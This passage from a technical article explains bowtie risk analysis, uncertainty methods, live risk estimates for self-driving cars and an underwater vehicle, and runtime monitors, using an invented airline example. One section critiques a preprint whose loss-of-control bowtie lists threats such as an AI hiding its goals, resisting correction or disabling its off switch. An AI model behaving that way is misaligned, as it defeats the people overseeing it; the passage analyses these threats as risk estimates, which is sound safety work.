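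Rostami tests the conversion on a 2006 accident at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois, where flammable vapour overflowed from a heated mixing tank and ignited, killing one person. In the analysis, the alarm has a failure probability of 0.0013 if the vapour ignites and 0.225 if it doesn't. The bowtie and the network produced the same results because the analyst had already used the appropriate figure on each branch of the bowtie. Conversion alone therefore doesn't correct errors in a bowtie. If the airline copied 0.28 and 0.5 into a network without an arrow between the barriers, it would get 560 again.

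The network makes the dependence visible and can calculate backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. If an approach ends in the top event, the probability that the crew had ignored an alert is 648 ÷ 968, or 67%. In the Bellwood example, Rostami entered a fire with moderate damage and few casualties as the outcome. The most probable explanation, with a probability of 0.244, was that a pneumatic control unit, a thermometer and a fan belt had all failed.

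An analyst can also enter repeated observations. Over four hypothetical years of incidents at the tank, the estimated probability of the worst outcome rose by four orders of magnitude, even though it had not occurred. The thesis describes evidence only from incidents in which vapour had already escaped. An airline that entered only its top events would greatly overestimate how common they are, so it also has to enter the approaches in which no top event occurred.

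### The data a network needs

The extra arrow from the alert to the callout replaces one failure rate with three. The 36% doesn't affect the top event, but the airline has to measure the 80% and the 90%. It can measure the 80% in simulator sessions based on approaches that the model missed.

The 90% is harder to measure. Instructors can't measure it by telling pilots to ignore the alert, because a pilot following that instruction has no reason of their own to ignore the callout as well. The airline has to wait for crews to ignore alerts without being told to. If crews ignore one in five, the airline would need about 250 alerts to collect 50 such cases.

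If the callout failed on 40 of 50 missed problems and 45 of 50 ignored alerts, the 95% ranges for its failure rates would be 66% to 90% and 78% to 97%. Combining the two low ends and the two high ends gives 826 to 1,058 top events a year, so even 100 well-chosen cases would show that 560 a year is too low.

Each further arrow into the callout multiplies the number of failure rates in its table. If the callout also depended on whether there was a strong tailwind, the table would need six rates. Adding five types of runway would increase that to 30, and estimating each from 50 cases would take 1,500 cases. With too few cases, experts have to estimate the rates, and a detailed network may then be no more accurate than a simple one. The airline should add an arrow only if it has reason to expect a real difference and a way to estimate it.

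### Distributions and intervals

*Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis* (Ferdous, Khan and colleagues, 2011) compares several ways to carry uncertain inputs through the two halves of a bowtie. When analysts have a reasonable basis for giving each input a probability distribution, they can use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result, repeats this thousands of times and reports the spread of the results.

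For the airline, each run could draw a miss rate and a response rate that fit the test results. With the callout fixed at 0.5, about 95% of the runs would give between 400 and 800 top events a year. This is narrower than the earlier range of 310 to 880 because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst in the same run. To include chance variation, the analyst adds a second level of simulation that runs several years of flights for each drawn pair of rates.

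The dependent figure of 968 is outside even the wider of those ranges. More runs would not help, because the callout's failure probability is fixed at one half in every run, and a simulation's range reflects uncertainty only in the quantities that the analyst allows to vary.

Intervals need less information. The analyst gives each input a lowest and highest value and calculates the lowest and highest possible results, without saying which values in between are more likely. Intervals can also cover unknown dependence. If two barriers fail with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both fail must satisfy

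$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\leq\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\leq\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

These are called the Fréchet limits. For failure rates of 0.28 and 0.5, they allow between 0 and 1,120 top events a year. At the upper limit, the callout fails every time the alert does. If the airline is confident that a failed alert doesn't make the callout more reliable, the range shrinks to between 560 and 1,120. That range is still wide, but it includes 968, which the simulation missed. Intervals are therefore a good choice when the airline knows the two average failure rates but not how the barriers fail together.

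### Fuzzy sets

Experts often prefer words to probabilities. A training captain may be willing to call the risk of a failed callout "moderate" but not to give it a figure. Fuzzy set theory turns such words into ranges with a graded edge. In a triangular fuzzy number, the most plausible value has a membership of 1, and membership falls to 0 at the lowest and highest values. For a chosen membership level $\alpha$, the range is

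$$[\,p_L + \alpha(p_m - p_L),\;\; p_R - \alpha(p_R - p_m)\,]$$

where $p_L$, $p_m$ and $p_R$ are the lowest, most plausible and highest values. Suppose the captain's "moderate" means 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. With the alert's 0.28 and independent barriers, the airline would have 336 to 896 top events a year at level 0, 448 to 728 at level 0.5 and 560 at level 1. Membership describes how well a value fits the captain's word, so the range at level 0.5 is not a 50% confidence interval.

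Converting words to numbers can change the answer substantially. In a worked example by Ferdous and colleagues, a runaway chemical reaction has a top-event probability of 0.000316 when calculated from ordinary probabilities and 0.00871, about 28 times as high, when calculated from verbal grades. Most of the increase comes from a single valve with a failure probability of 0.001. The scale's lowest grade, "very low", runs from 0 to 0.05, and its middle value of 0.025 is 25 times the valve's original probability.

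Fuzzy sets are therefore reasonable for an early comparison when the team has only verbal judgements, provided the experts agree on what each word means. They are a poor choice for a reliable barrier whose failure rate the team has measured. *Safety assessment of process systems using fuzzy extended Bow tie (FEBT) model* (Zarei, Yazdi and colleagues, 2019) uses a more elaborate kind of fuzzy number in a bowtie, but the words still need to be defined.

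Ferdous and colleagues also put dependence into words, using a coefficient $C$ that runs from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect dependence:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \big[1 - (1 - C)(1 - p_1)\big] \times p_2$$

With $p_1$ = 0.5 for the callout and $p_2$ = 0.28 for the alert, the airline's 968 top events correspond to a coefficient of about 0.73. On the scale, "strong" covers coefficients from 0.45 to 0.85, which would give 812 to 1,036 top events. If an expert had judged the dependence to be strong, the airline's estimate would therefore have been much closer to 968 than if it had assumed independence.

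However, the formula's result depends on the order of the two barriers. Swapping them would give about 1,610 top events a year, which is impossible because the alert fails only 1,120 times. The same problem affects a published example. For a gas leak that ignites and then explodes, Ferdous and colleagues report that perfect dependence makes the outcome ten times as frequent. But they give ignition a probability of 0.9 and explosion 0.1, and the two cannot occur together more often than the rarer one. Perfect dependence could therefore raise the joint probability only from 0.09, its value under independence, to 0.1. An analyst who uses this formula should put the barrier that fails less often second and check the result against the Fréchet limits.

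### Evidence theory

Evidence theory lets experts state how much they don't know. Each expert divides a total weight of 1 between "this will happen", "this will not happen" and "I can't say". The weight on "this will happen" is the belief, and adding the undecided weight gives the plausibility. The probability should lie between the two.

In an example from Ferdous and colleagues, two experts judge whether leaking gas will ignite. The first gives a weight of 0.8 to yes, 0.1 to no and 0.1 to undecided, while the second gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The analyst combines these judgments by multiplying each of the first expert's weights by each of the second's. The experts conflict where one says yes and the other says no, and the products for those pairs add up to 0.30.

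The Dempster–Shafer rule discards that 0.30 and scales up the rest, which gives a range of 0.89 to 0.90. Yager's rule adds it to the undecided weight, which gives 0.62 to 0.93. The Dempster–Shafer range is very narrow for two experts who disagree, and its belief is higher than that of either expert. Yager's rule is the safer choice when experts disagree.

Both rules assume that the experts reached their views independently. If two engineers have read the same test report, combining their views would count the same evidence twice, much as a bowtie can count one shared sensor as two barriers. Evidence theory is useful when several experts have incomplete knowledge from different sources. *Quantitative Risk Analysis in an Uncertain and Dynamic Environment* (Ferdous, 2011) applies evidence theory and fuzzy sets to a bowtie of the accident at BP's Texas City refinery. *Fuzzy evidence theory and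 Bayesian networks for process systems risk analysis* (Yazdi and Kabir, 2018) links both methods to a Bayesian network, so that analysts can revise the experts' estimates as evidence arrives.

| Method | Use it when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions with Monte Carlo simulation | Tests or records support the shape of each distribution | A guessed shape, or independence between inputs, makes the result look too precise |
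| Intervals | The team can defend limits but not the likelihoods within them, or doesn't know how barriers depend on each other | The range may be too wide to support a decision |
| Fuzzy sets | Experts can give only verbal judgements | The scale of words may determine the answer |
| Evidence theory | Several independent experts have partial or conflicting knowledge | The combination rule may hide the conflict |

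The airline can mix these methods. It has test data for the model and the crew's response, so distributions suit both. It does not yet have data on how the callout performs after the alert has failed, so an interval is better for that failure rate for now.

### A bowtie for losing control of AI

A preprint posted in June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, shows how precise a simulation can look when its inputs are very uncertain. It uses a bowtie to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Five of the six threats are things an AI might do: repeatedly improve itself, seek power, hide its real goals, stop accepting correction, or disable its off switch. The sixth is people misusing AI as a weapon.

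Each threat has two or three barriers. The most likely value for the probability of an AI hiding its goals is 0.20, and the three barriers against this threat fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. This path contributes 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%. At the most likely values, the six paths add up to 12.4%.

To represent uncertainty, the preprint gives each input a triangular distribution with a lowest, most likely and highest value, such as 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 for the threat above. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs then gives a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The preprint presents the narrow interval as a sign of consistent and robust results, but it also reports that the experts' estimates vary much more widely, from 10% to 80% in one survey.

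The interval is narrow mainly because each run draws every input independently, so high values for some threats tend to offset low values for others and the total stays near the middle. In the preprint's sensitivity test, the total is 8.2% with all six threats at their lowest values and 17.9% with all six at their highest. These are extremes, so they are not directly comparable with a 90% interval. But a rough calculation from the published inputs gives a 90% interval of about 9.5% to 16.5% if the threats rise and fall together, more than twice as wide as the published one.

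The threat estimates should probably be correlated, because they draw on the same few surveys, essays and reports, and several depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. If those sources overstate one threat, they may overstate the others.

The same problem affects barriers that appear more than once. Limits on computing power appear on three paths, as do alignment techniques, which are meant to keep an AI's goals in line with people's. Monitoring and international governance appear on two paths each. The preprint lists every appearance as a separate input and says that each run sampled independent values, so it seems to have drawn repeated barriers separately. In a single run, the same limits on computing power could be strong against an AI that improves itself and weak against one that seeks power.

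By the same rough calculation, drawing each repeated barrier once per run would widen the interval from about 3.7 to 4.5 percentage points. The published interval is 3.1 points wide, narrower than the roughly 3.7 points that separate draws should give, and the preprint does not explain the difference.

Dependence between barriers on the same path matters much more. An AI that can hide its goals from monitoring may also appear to have passed its alignment training. At the most likely values, the barriers on each path could, under the Fréchet limits, all fail together as often as the most reliable one fails. The probabilities of the six paths would then add up to about 38%, three times the published median. Nobody knows how close the real dependence is to that limit, but an interval that ends at 14.4% excludes most of the possible values.

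Some entries would also fail the tests for drawing a bowtie. A disabled off switch is a failed barrier, but the preprint lists it as a threat, with redundant off switches as the barrier against it. The threats also overlap, since a power-seeking AI might well hide its goals and disable its off switch, but the preprint treats them as mutually exclusive.

The severity score has a more basic problem. According to the abstract, the expected severity is 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, conditional on the top event. The preprint concludes that recovery barriers would limit the harm in most scenarios even after a loss of control. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of the top event:

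$$\text{expected severity} = \sum_k P(\text{top event}) \times \prod_j q_{kj} \times s_k$$

where $q_{kj}$ is the failure probability of recovery barrier $j$ for consequence $k$, and $s_k$ is that consequence's severity. With the published inputs, the formula gives about 1.8, close to the reported score. The score is therefore low largely because it includes the 87% chance that control is never lost, and it is not conditional on the top event.

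Leaving out that probability gives a conditional score of about 14, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 10. The score is too high because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together, and their conditional probabilities total 1.6. The preprint's figures therefore don't support its conclusion that recovery barriers would usually keep the harm low.

The preprint lists all its inputs, which makes these checks possible. It also states that many of the barrier figures are inferences without a direct source. Intervals would suit such inputs better than triangular distributions. The total is about 4% with every input at its most favourable value and about 30% with every input at its least favourable, even before allowing for barriers that fail together.

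## Recalculating risk while the system runs

The airline's 968 top events a year is an average over every kind of approach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one demand in ten comes in conditions unfamiliar to the model, where the alert detects only 70% of demands. To keep its overall rate at 90%, it must detect about 92% of the others. If crews and callouts perform as before, 36.6% of demands in unfamiliar conditions end in the top event, compared with 22.8% of the rest. A whole year of unfamiliar conditions would bring

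$$4{,}000 \times (0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.14 \times 0.9) = 1{,}464$$

top events instead of 968. (The 0.14 is the share of demands on which the alert sounds and the crew ignore it.)

A crew who meet a demand in unfamiliar conditions run 1.6 times the risk of other crews, but the bowtie uses the same average numbers for both. To show the difference, the bowtie needs numbers that change with the conditions, and the system must be able to recognise those conditions while it operates.

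### Numbers that depend on the state

*ReSonAte*, which Charles Hartsell and colleagues at Vanderbilt University published in 2021, was an early attempt to do this with a bowtie. It keeps the diagram and replaces each fixed number with a function of the current state, $s$. The state has three parts: the faults now present in the system, the environmental conditions (such as rain) and the outputs of runtime monitors, which are programs that watch for faults or unfamiliar inputs. The basic sum then becomes

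$$f_{\text{top}}(s) = \sum_i \left( f_i(s) \times \prod_j \big[1 - b_{ij}(s)\big] \right)$$

where $f_i(s)$ is the frequency of threat $i$ in state $s$, and $b_{ij}(s)$ is the probability that barrier $j$ on its path succeeds. The frequency of a consequence is $f_{\text{top}}(s)$ multiplied by the chance that every recovery barrier on its path fails in the same state.

The main example is a self-driving car in CARLA, a driving simulator. A learned controller steers the car using camera images, and a separate emergency brake uses radar.

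| Place on the diagram | Entry | What sets its number |
|---|---|---|
| Threat 1 | A pedestrian crosses the road | A rate per minute measured in the simulator |
| Threat 2 | Another vehicle is in the car's path | A rate per minute measured in the simulator |
| Prevention barrier on both threat paths | The learned controller slows the car in time | Detectors for blur and blockage on three cameras; a monitor for unfamiliar images |
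| Top event | The car approaches an obstruction at an unsafe speed | The sum over both threats |
| Recovery barrier | The emergency brake stops the car | Rainfall; whether the radar works |
| Consequence | The car hits the obstruction | The top event's rate times the brake's failure probability |

These invented figures show the calculation. In clear weather, the car meets 0.5 pedestrians and 1 vehicle a minute, the controller handles 80% of them, and the brake handles 70% of what remains. The top event then occurs 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 times a minute, and collisions occur 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 times a minute. In heavy rain, each barrier handles only half of what reaches it, so collisions rise to 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 a minute. If collisions occur at random at a rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one in time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. For one minute, that is about 9% in clear weather and 31%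 in heavy rain.

### Estimating the functions in simulation

To find out how well a barrier works, the developers simulate one threat at a time. For the controller's response to vehicles, they ran 300 scenes, each with one threatening vehicle and no pedestrians, and varied the weather and camera faults. The barrier failed if the car approached the vehicle at an unsafe speed. With only one threat present, the barrier's failure probability is the frequency of the top event divided by the frequency of the threat.

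This makes each failure easy to attribute, but it leaves out combinations. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a stopped van may be harder to handle than a pedestrian or a van alone.

The next difficulty is a shortage of data. The controller's success depends on six yes-or-no detectors and one continuous monitor. The six detectors alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 scenes would provide fewer than five for each. The developers therefore estimate the effect of each detector separately. If $n$ scenes have a particular condition and the top event occurs in $k$ of them, Laplace's rule of succession gives

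$$P(b \mid s_j) = 1 - \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The extra 1 and 2 stop a small sample from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. If the barrier works in all eight scenes with a blurred camera, the estimate is 90%.

The estimate is a single figure, so it doesn't show how little data supports it. The developers list confidence bounds as future work. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, suggests recording a full distribution of the failure probability for each range of inputs, which would preserve that information. The proposal is conceptual and includes no data.

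The separate estimates then have to become one function. For $k$ conditions, the formula is

$$P(b \mid s_1, \dots, s_k) = \frac{\prod_{j=1}^{k} P(b \mid s_j)}{P(b)^{k-1}}$$

where $P(b)$ is the barrier's average success. Suppose the controller succeeds 60% of the time overall, 50% when the left camera is blurred and 45% when the right one is. With both blurred, the formula gives 0.50 × 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 37.5%.

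The paper numbers the conditions from 0 to $m$, so its printed exponent of $m-1$ is one too low. If a barrier works 90% of the time and neither of two conditions affects it, the printed formula would give 81% instead of 90%.

Even the correct version assumes that the conditions occur independently of each other and that they remain independent among the cases where the barrier succeeds. A team can sometimes tell that at least one assumption is false because the formula gives a probability above 100%. For example, if the controller succeeded 80% of the time in dry weather and 85% in daylight, with the same 60% average, the formula would give 113% for a dry day. The team would then need to estimate the success rate for that combination directly.

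For the continuous monitor, the developers fit a smooth curve. Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a follow-up from the same group, print one for a similar car:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.049(m - 5.754)}}$$

This is the monitor's contribution to the barrier's success when the monitor's output is $m$. It falls from 0.57 when $m$ is 0 to 0.33 when $m$ is 20, the threshold for classing an image as unfamiliar. The estimated risk therefore starts to rise before the monitor raises an alarm.

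### Results from the driving simulator

The developers tested the finished bowtie in 46 kinds of scene that varied in weather, brightness and camera faults. They compared the estimated collision rate with the number of collisions in 608 simulated runs. On average, the car had 0.829 collisions a minute.

The natural baseline is a fixed rate of 0.829 for every run. The log-likelihood measures how well each set of rates fits the collisions that occurred, with higher values being better. It was −740.7 for the fixed rate and −709.8 for the changing rate. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is a difference between logarithms. The ratio itself is $e^{30.9}$, or about 26 trillion. It is this large because it accumulates over 608 runs. For a typical single run, the changing rate made the actual result only about 5% more probable.

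The comparison is fair to the fixed rate, because the developers calculated that rate from the same collisions it had to predict, which nobody could have done in advance. But a constant is easy to beat. A simple formula based on rainfall and camera faults might also have beaten it, so the result does not show how much the bowtie contributed. The paper also mentions using a few of 46 randomly generated scenes to estimate the functions. If these are the same 46 it used for validation, the test was slightly easier than it looks.

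The estimates closely tracked the collision rate up to one collision a minute, but were too high above that. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it could make a car stop when slowing down would have been enough.

The risk calculation added only 0.3 milliseconds to each cycle, but the monitors that supply its inputs were much slower. A cycle took 24 milliseconds with the controller alone and 217 milliseconds with the monitors. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.3 metres in 24 milliseconds and 3 metres in 217 milliseconds. *ReSonAte* notes that real-time systems often have deadlines of tens of milliseconds, which the version with monitors would miss.

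The developers also smoothed the estimate with a moving average over 20 values. If each value takes one cycle, a sudden change takes over four seconds to have its full effect, and the car travels another 60 metres in that time. In one published run, the image became too bright at 27 seconds and the car crashed at 38 seconds, so a four-second delay would use up more than a third of the available warning time.

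### The underwater vehicle

The second example is a small underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The threat is an obstacle less than 30 metres away, and the top event is an obstacle less than 5 metres away. The developers estimated the functions from 350 simulations.

In the reported run, one thruster's efficiency dropped to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. This is the desired behaviour, but the result is preliminary. The paper does not compare these estimates with actual collisions, and it describes the larger validation as still in progress.

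### When the state is uncertain

In these tests, the simulator supplied the exact weather. A real car has to measure it, and may not know whether the road ahead is dry or icy. The natural solution is to give each possible state a probability, $P(s)$, and average over them. *ReSonAte* does this in two separate steps, first for the top event and then for the recovery barriers:

$$f_c = \left(\sum_s P(s)\, f_{\text{top}}(s)\right) \times \left(\sum_s P(s)\, q(s)\right)$$

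where $q(s)$ is the chance that all recovery barriers fail. This is wrong whenever the same conditions affect both halves of the bowtie. Take two equally likely states:

| | Top events a minute | Recovery fails | Collisions a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Icy road | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 |

Averaging the two halves separately gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 collisions a minute. The true average is 0.23, more than half as high again, because most top events happen on the icy road, where the brake is at its worst. The correct formula multiplies within each state before averaging:

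$$f_c = \sum_s P(s)\, f_{\text{top}}(s)\, q(s)$$

The error disappears when the state is known exactly, because there is only one state to average over, so it should not have affected the published tests. But a team that used the formula at the design stage, when it knows only how often each kind of weather occurs, would underestimate the risk. This could plausibly happen with rain, which weakens both the car's cameras and its radar.

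### Barriers that share an unmeasured cause

*ReSonAte* assumes that barriers fail independently within each state, which is a weaker assumption than independence overall. The model can represent rain making both the controller and the brake less reliable, because the state includes rain, but it cannot represent a shared cause that nobody measures.

The airline's most important shared cause, a captain's determination to land, is of this kind because no sensor detects it. If the airline gave the callout a fixed failure rate of 0.5, the live calculation would give about 524 top events in a year of ordinary conditions and 880 in a year of unfamiliar ones, instead of 913 and 1,464. The estimate would rise when conditions became unfamiliar but would still be far too low. To correct it, the airline would have to make the callout's failure rate depend on what happened to the alert, as the arrow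 between them does in a Bayesian network.

### Rare failures

The simulated car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, which means the chance of at least one in any given minute was about 56%. Because failures were so frequent, a few hundred scenes were enough to estimate a barrier's effectiveness. The developers acknowledge that a finished product would fail far less often.

Suppose a barrier fails once in 1,000 demands. In 300 random scenes, the team would most likely see no failures, and Laplace's rule would give a failure probability of 1 in 302, more than three times too high. If only ten scenes had a particular fault, the estimate for that fault would be 1 in 12. These estimates would reflect how many scenes the team had run and provide almost no information about the barrier.

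Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to solve this by searching for dangerous scenes instead of choosing them at random. One of their methods looks for scenes similar to any risky one it finds. The other builds a statistical model of the risk and uses it to pick the next scene. In samples of 250 scenes, 83% of the first method's scenes and 92% of the second's counted as high-risk, compared with 66% of those chosen at random.

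These percentages need careful interpretation because Ramakrishna and colleagues scored each scene by adding the live bowtie's risk estimate to the car's actual traffic violations. A search guided by that score will find scenes with high bowtie risk estimates, whether or not they are dangerous. Violations remained low, which the researchers attribute to a well-trained controller and a good emergency brake.

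The statistical method was also slow, running 19 scenes in an hour, compared with 47 for random choice and 46 for the neighbourhood search. At the percentages above, that is about 17 high-risk scenes an hour for the statistical method, 31 for random choice and 38 for the neighbourhood search. The neighbourhood search would therefore be the better choice when simulation time is limited.

They then retrained the controller with 50 of the high-risk scenes. Violations occurred in 6 of 80 test scenes with the new version and in 11 with the old one. This is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance. To estimate a barrier's average failure rate from deliberately dangerous scenes, analysts also have to re-weight the scenes to match actual use, as with the airline's extra tailwind tests.

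### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A live risk estimate depends on its monitors. If they report that everything is normal, the calculation returns the normal risk, even if its formulas are precise. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor and applies them to a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The last column of the table adapts them to the airline's alert.

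| Monitor | What it checks | For the airline's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the system is within its approved operating conditions | The runway and flap setting are on the approved list |
| Out of distribution | Whether the input differs from the training data | The pattern of speed changes is unlike any recorded approach |
| Out of model scope | Whether the model is likely to be wrong on this input | The score jumps between high and low within a few seconds |

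The first kind is the easiest to check, because engineers can write the approved conditions as rules. But a model can fail within those conditions. The second kind looks for unfamiliar inputs, which Dario and colleagues explain are only a rough guide to errors. A model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. The third kind tries to detect errors directly, though its methods often overlap with those of the second. The airline should therefore judge any monitor by how many of the alert's misses it catches and by how well it recognises unusual weather.

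The monitor in the self-driving car belongs to the second kind. It is a neural network that compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. It was trained on 6,000 simulated images of clear and rainy scenes, so it reconstructs similar images well and others badly. The monitor accumulates evidence from the reconstruction errors and reports a high value when the images stop resembling the training data. In tests with very bright scenes, it had an F1 score of 98%. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bright scenes that the monitor detects. Brightness is one of the easier changes to detect, so the monitor may score lower on other changes.

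Imperfect monitors can still be useful if the barrier functions allow for their errors. Suppose the airline's monitor flags 80% of demands in unfamiliar conditions and 10% of the others. Fewer than half of the flagged demands are really unfamiliar, so the alert detects 82% of flagged demands, not the 70% it detects in unfamiliar conditions. A function fitted to recorded flights would automatically return 82%. But a live estimate can adjust only to changes that its designers measured. If unfamiliar conditions became three times as common, the alert would detect only 75% of flagged demands, while the function would still return 82%.

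### Newer methods

Live risk estimates were still uncommon years after the first paper. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) concludes that software that changes its own behaviour has largely made decisions without using risk estimates. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to address this, mostly without a full bowtie.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) convert a fault tree for a self-parking car into a Bayesian network and add nodes for the completeness of the training data, the model's uncertainty and the quality of its tests. During operation, the car feeds the current weather, light and speed into the network, which returns a confidence score for each part of the safety argument. The score indicates how far to trust the evidence, so an engineer could not use it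 directly as a failure probability on a bowtie.

They also use simulation results to refine the limits within which the car may operate. Their example shows why someone has to check the resulting rules. As printed, one rule puts speeds above 44 km/h outside the limits, and another puts some speeds above 57 km/h back inside them. Together, the rules imply that speeding up can make it safer to park the car, which few safety engineers would accept.

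*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar network to a simulated convoy in which automated cars follow a leader. One model classifies speed-limit signs, and a detector called SafeML compares each image with the training images for the predicted sign. The network then calculates probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", each with a recommended action.

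Without the detector, a misread sign could leave "fully safe" as the most probable state, at 42%, even when the car was exceeding the true limit. With the detector, a warning made "critical ML failure" the most probable state, at 54%, although the car's speed, distance and sensors all seemed fine. The network would then switch the car to a simpler cruise control mode.

The test was small. In ten listed cases, the detector raised eight warnings, two of them for signs that the model had read correctly. The paper also reports occasional misses. The 54% was identical in all six warnings where the car was below the limit it had read, so the network behaved much like a switch. The paper's formula for the detector raises a warning if any one of three colour channels looks unusual, but a sentence below it requires all three. The first version would give more false alarms but fewer misses than the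 second. Arshadizadeh and colleagues leave tests of real-time performance for later.

*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity, without a bowtie diagram, so that a car can choose a low-risk path. The calculation also assigns some risk to near misses, so the car keeps a greater distance when it is less certain where other road users are. By contrast, the live bowtie in *ReSonAte* estimates only how often a consequence occurs, and the paper leaves changes in severity to future work.

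The bowtie has the advantage of showing where the risk comes from. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on continual monitoring of AI risk, criticises two recent frameworks for failing to split risk into parts that people can diagnose and control separately. One of them lets an AI agent act only if a safety margin remains above the estimated limit on unobserved risk. This rule can stop an action without identifying the problem. On a live bowtie, an engineer can see whether the estimate rose because more pedestrians appeared or because a camera became blurred, which call for different responses.

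### Acting on the estimate

A live estimate reduces risk only if it changes what the system or its users do. The self-driving car has a rough scale of possible responses. It can slow down when the risk rises a little, which gives both the controller and the brake more time. It can hand over to a driver if the driver is alert and has enough time to take control. It can stop if the risk passes a higher limit and stopping is safe, which it may not be on a motorway.

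The original paper gives stopping the car and surfacing the underwater vehicle as simple examples, and suggests switching between controllers as a future use. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, describe a related architecture in which a learned detector identifies a specific fault, a monitor checks whether to trust the detector, and the vehicle then reconfigures itself. Valiaveedu proposes a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system that runs in parallel and takes over when the risk becomes too high. This lets engineers concentrate their safety evidence on the conventional system, but the switch between the two systems must also work.

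Graded responses are harder to design than an emergency stop. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that many methods don't specify how to turn a higher risk into graded responses in real time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. The list for the airline's alert could look like this, with invented entries.

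| Item to specify | Entry for the alert |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The current winds resemble those in the training data |
| Signal and update rate | The unfamiliar-input score, once a second |
| Threshold | The score stays above the approved limit for five seconds |
| Response and deadline | The display shows "alert less reliable" at least two minutes before the decision height, and the monitoring pilot reads out speed and descent rate |
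| Authority | The captain confirms the message; the head of flight operations decides whether the alert stays in service |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that designers have to specify what happens when a monitor fails. If the airline's monitor stops sending scores, the display should stop showing the alert as reliable.

Obvious responses can increase the risk, so choosing one takes some arithmetic. If the airline switches the alert off in unfamiliar conditions, the callout is the only prevention barrier left, and a year of such conditions would bring 2,000 top events, compared with 1,464 if the weakened alert stayed on. Switching it off helps only if the crew become more attentive as a result and the callout's failure rate drops below 36.6%.

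Going around on every approach in unfamiliar conditions would be excessive. Only 4% of approaches are demands, so about 1.5% of approaches in these conditions would end in the top event, and more than 98% of the go-arounds would be unnecessary. Asking the monitoring pilot to read out two values would be far less disruptive. The airline would still have to test this in a simulator, because crews who hear that the alert is less reliable may pay more attention to their instruments or ignore the alert more often.

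The car needs the same kind of test. The published studies of the live bowtie compare estimated risk with collisions, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues report the probabilities of different safety states. To find out whether acting on the estimate prevents harm, a team would have to run the same scenes with and without the response enabled and count the collisions and unnecessary stops.

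## Keeping the bowtie true through drift and model updates

A live risk estimate can change with the weather from second to second, but it relies on functions that developers fitted to past data. Those functions go out of date when the model, the fleet or people's habits change, so somebody has to keep correcting them over years of service. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how to do this with a bowtie for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground.

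Denney and Pai's main concern is practical drift, in which a system in operation gradually departs from the conditions under which a regulator approved its risk. It often starts with a reasonable trade-off. Operators loosen one safeguard to save time, nothing bad happens, and the looser practice becomes normal. Denney and Pai compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic moving faster than the speed limit. Most of those journeys end safely, but they are riskier than journeys within the limit.

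### The taxiing bowtie

The aircraft follows the runway centreline. A neural network estimates its position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers it. The bowtie covers one set of conditions: a wet runway at dusk, with poor visibility, no crosswind and a speed of 25 knots (46 km/h).

| Place on the diagram | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat 1 | The controller malfunctions and steers the aircraft away from the centreline |
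| Threat 2 | The centreline markings are obscured |
| Prevention barriers | Runtime monitoring; controller failover; redundancy; perception failover, which disengages the neural network |
| Top event | The aircraft is further from the centreline than the limit allows |
| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking |
| Consequence | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway (a lateral excursion) |

The target is no more than one lateral excursion per million taxi operations. Denney and Pai also place the risk on a standard grid with five bands each for probability and severity. The risk is "medium" without the barriers and "low" with them.

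### Turning the target into indicators

A safety indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and a period of exposure. The target converts directly into an indicator, with lateral excursions as the measured quantity and a limit of one per million taxi operations. But this indicator is very slow to produce a result. At a hypothetical 500 taxi operations a day by aircraft with the system, a million would take five and a half years.

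Denney and Pai therefore divide the target among the parts of the bowtie, so that each event and barrier has its own indicator. They also adjust indicators for particular conditions. If a tenth of taxi operations happen on a wet runway at dusk, they change the exposure for those conditions to 100,000 operations and keep the threshold at one excursion.

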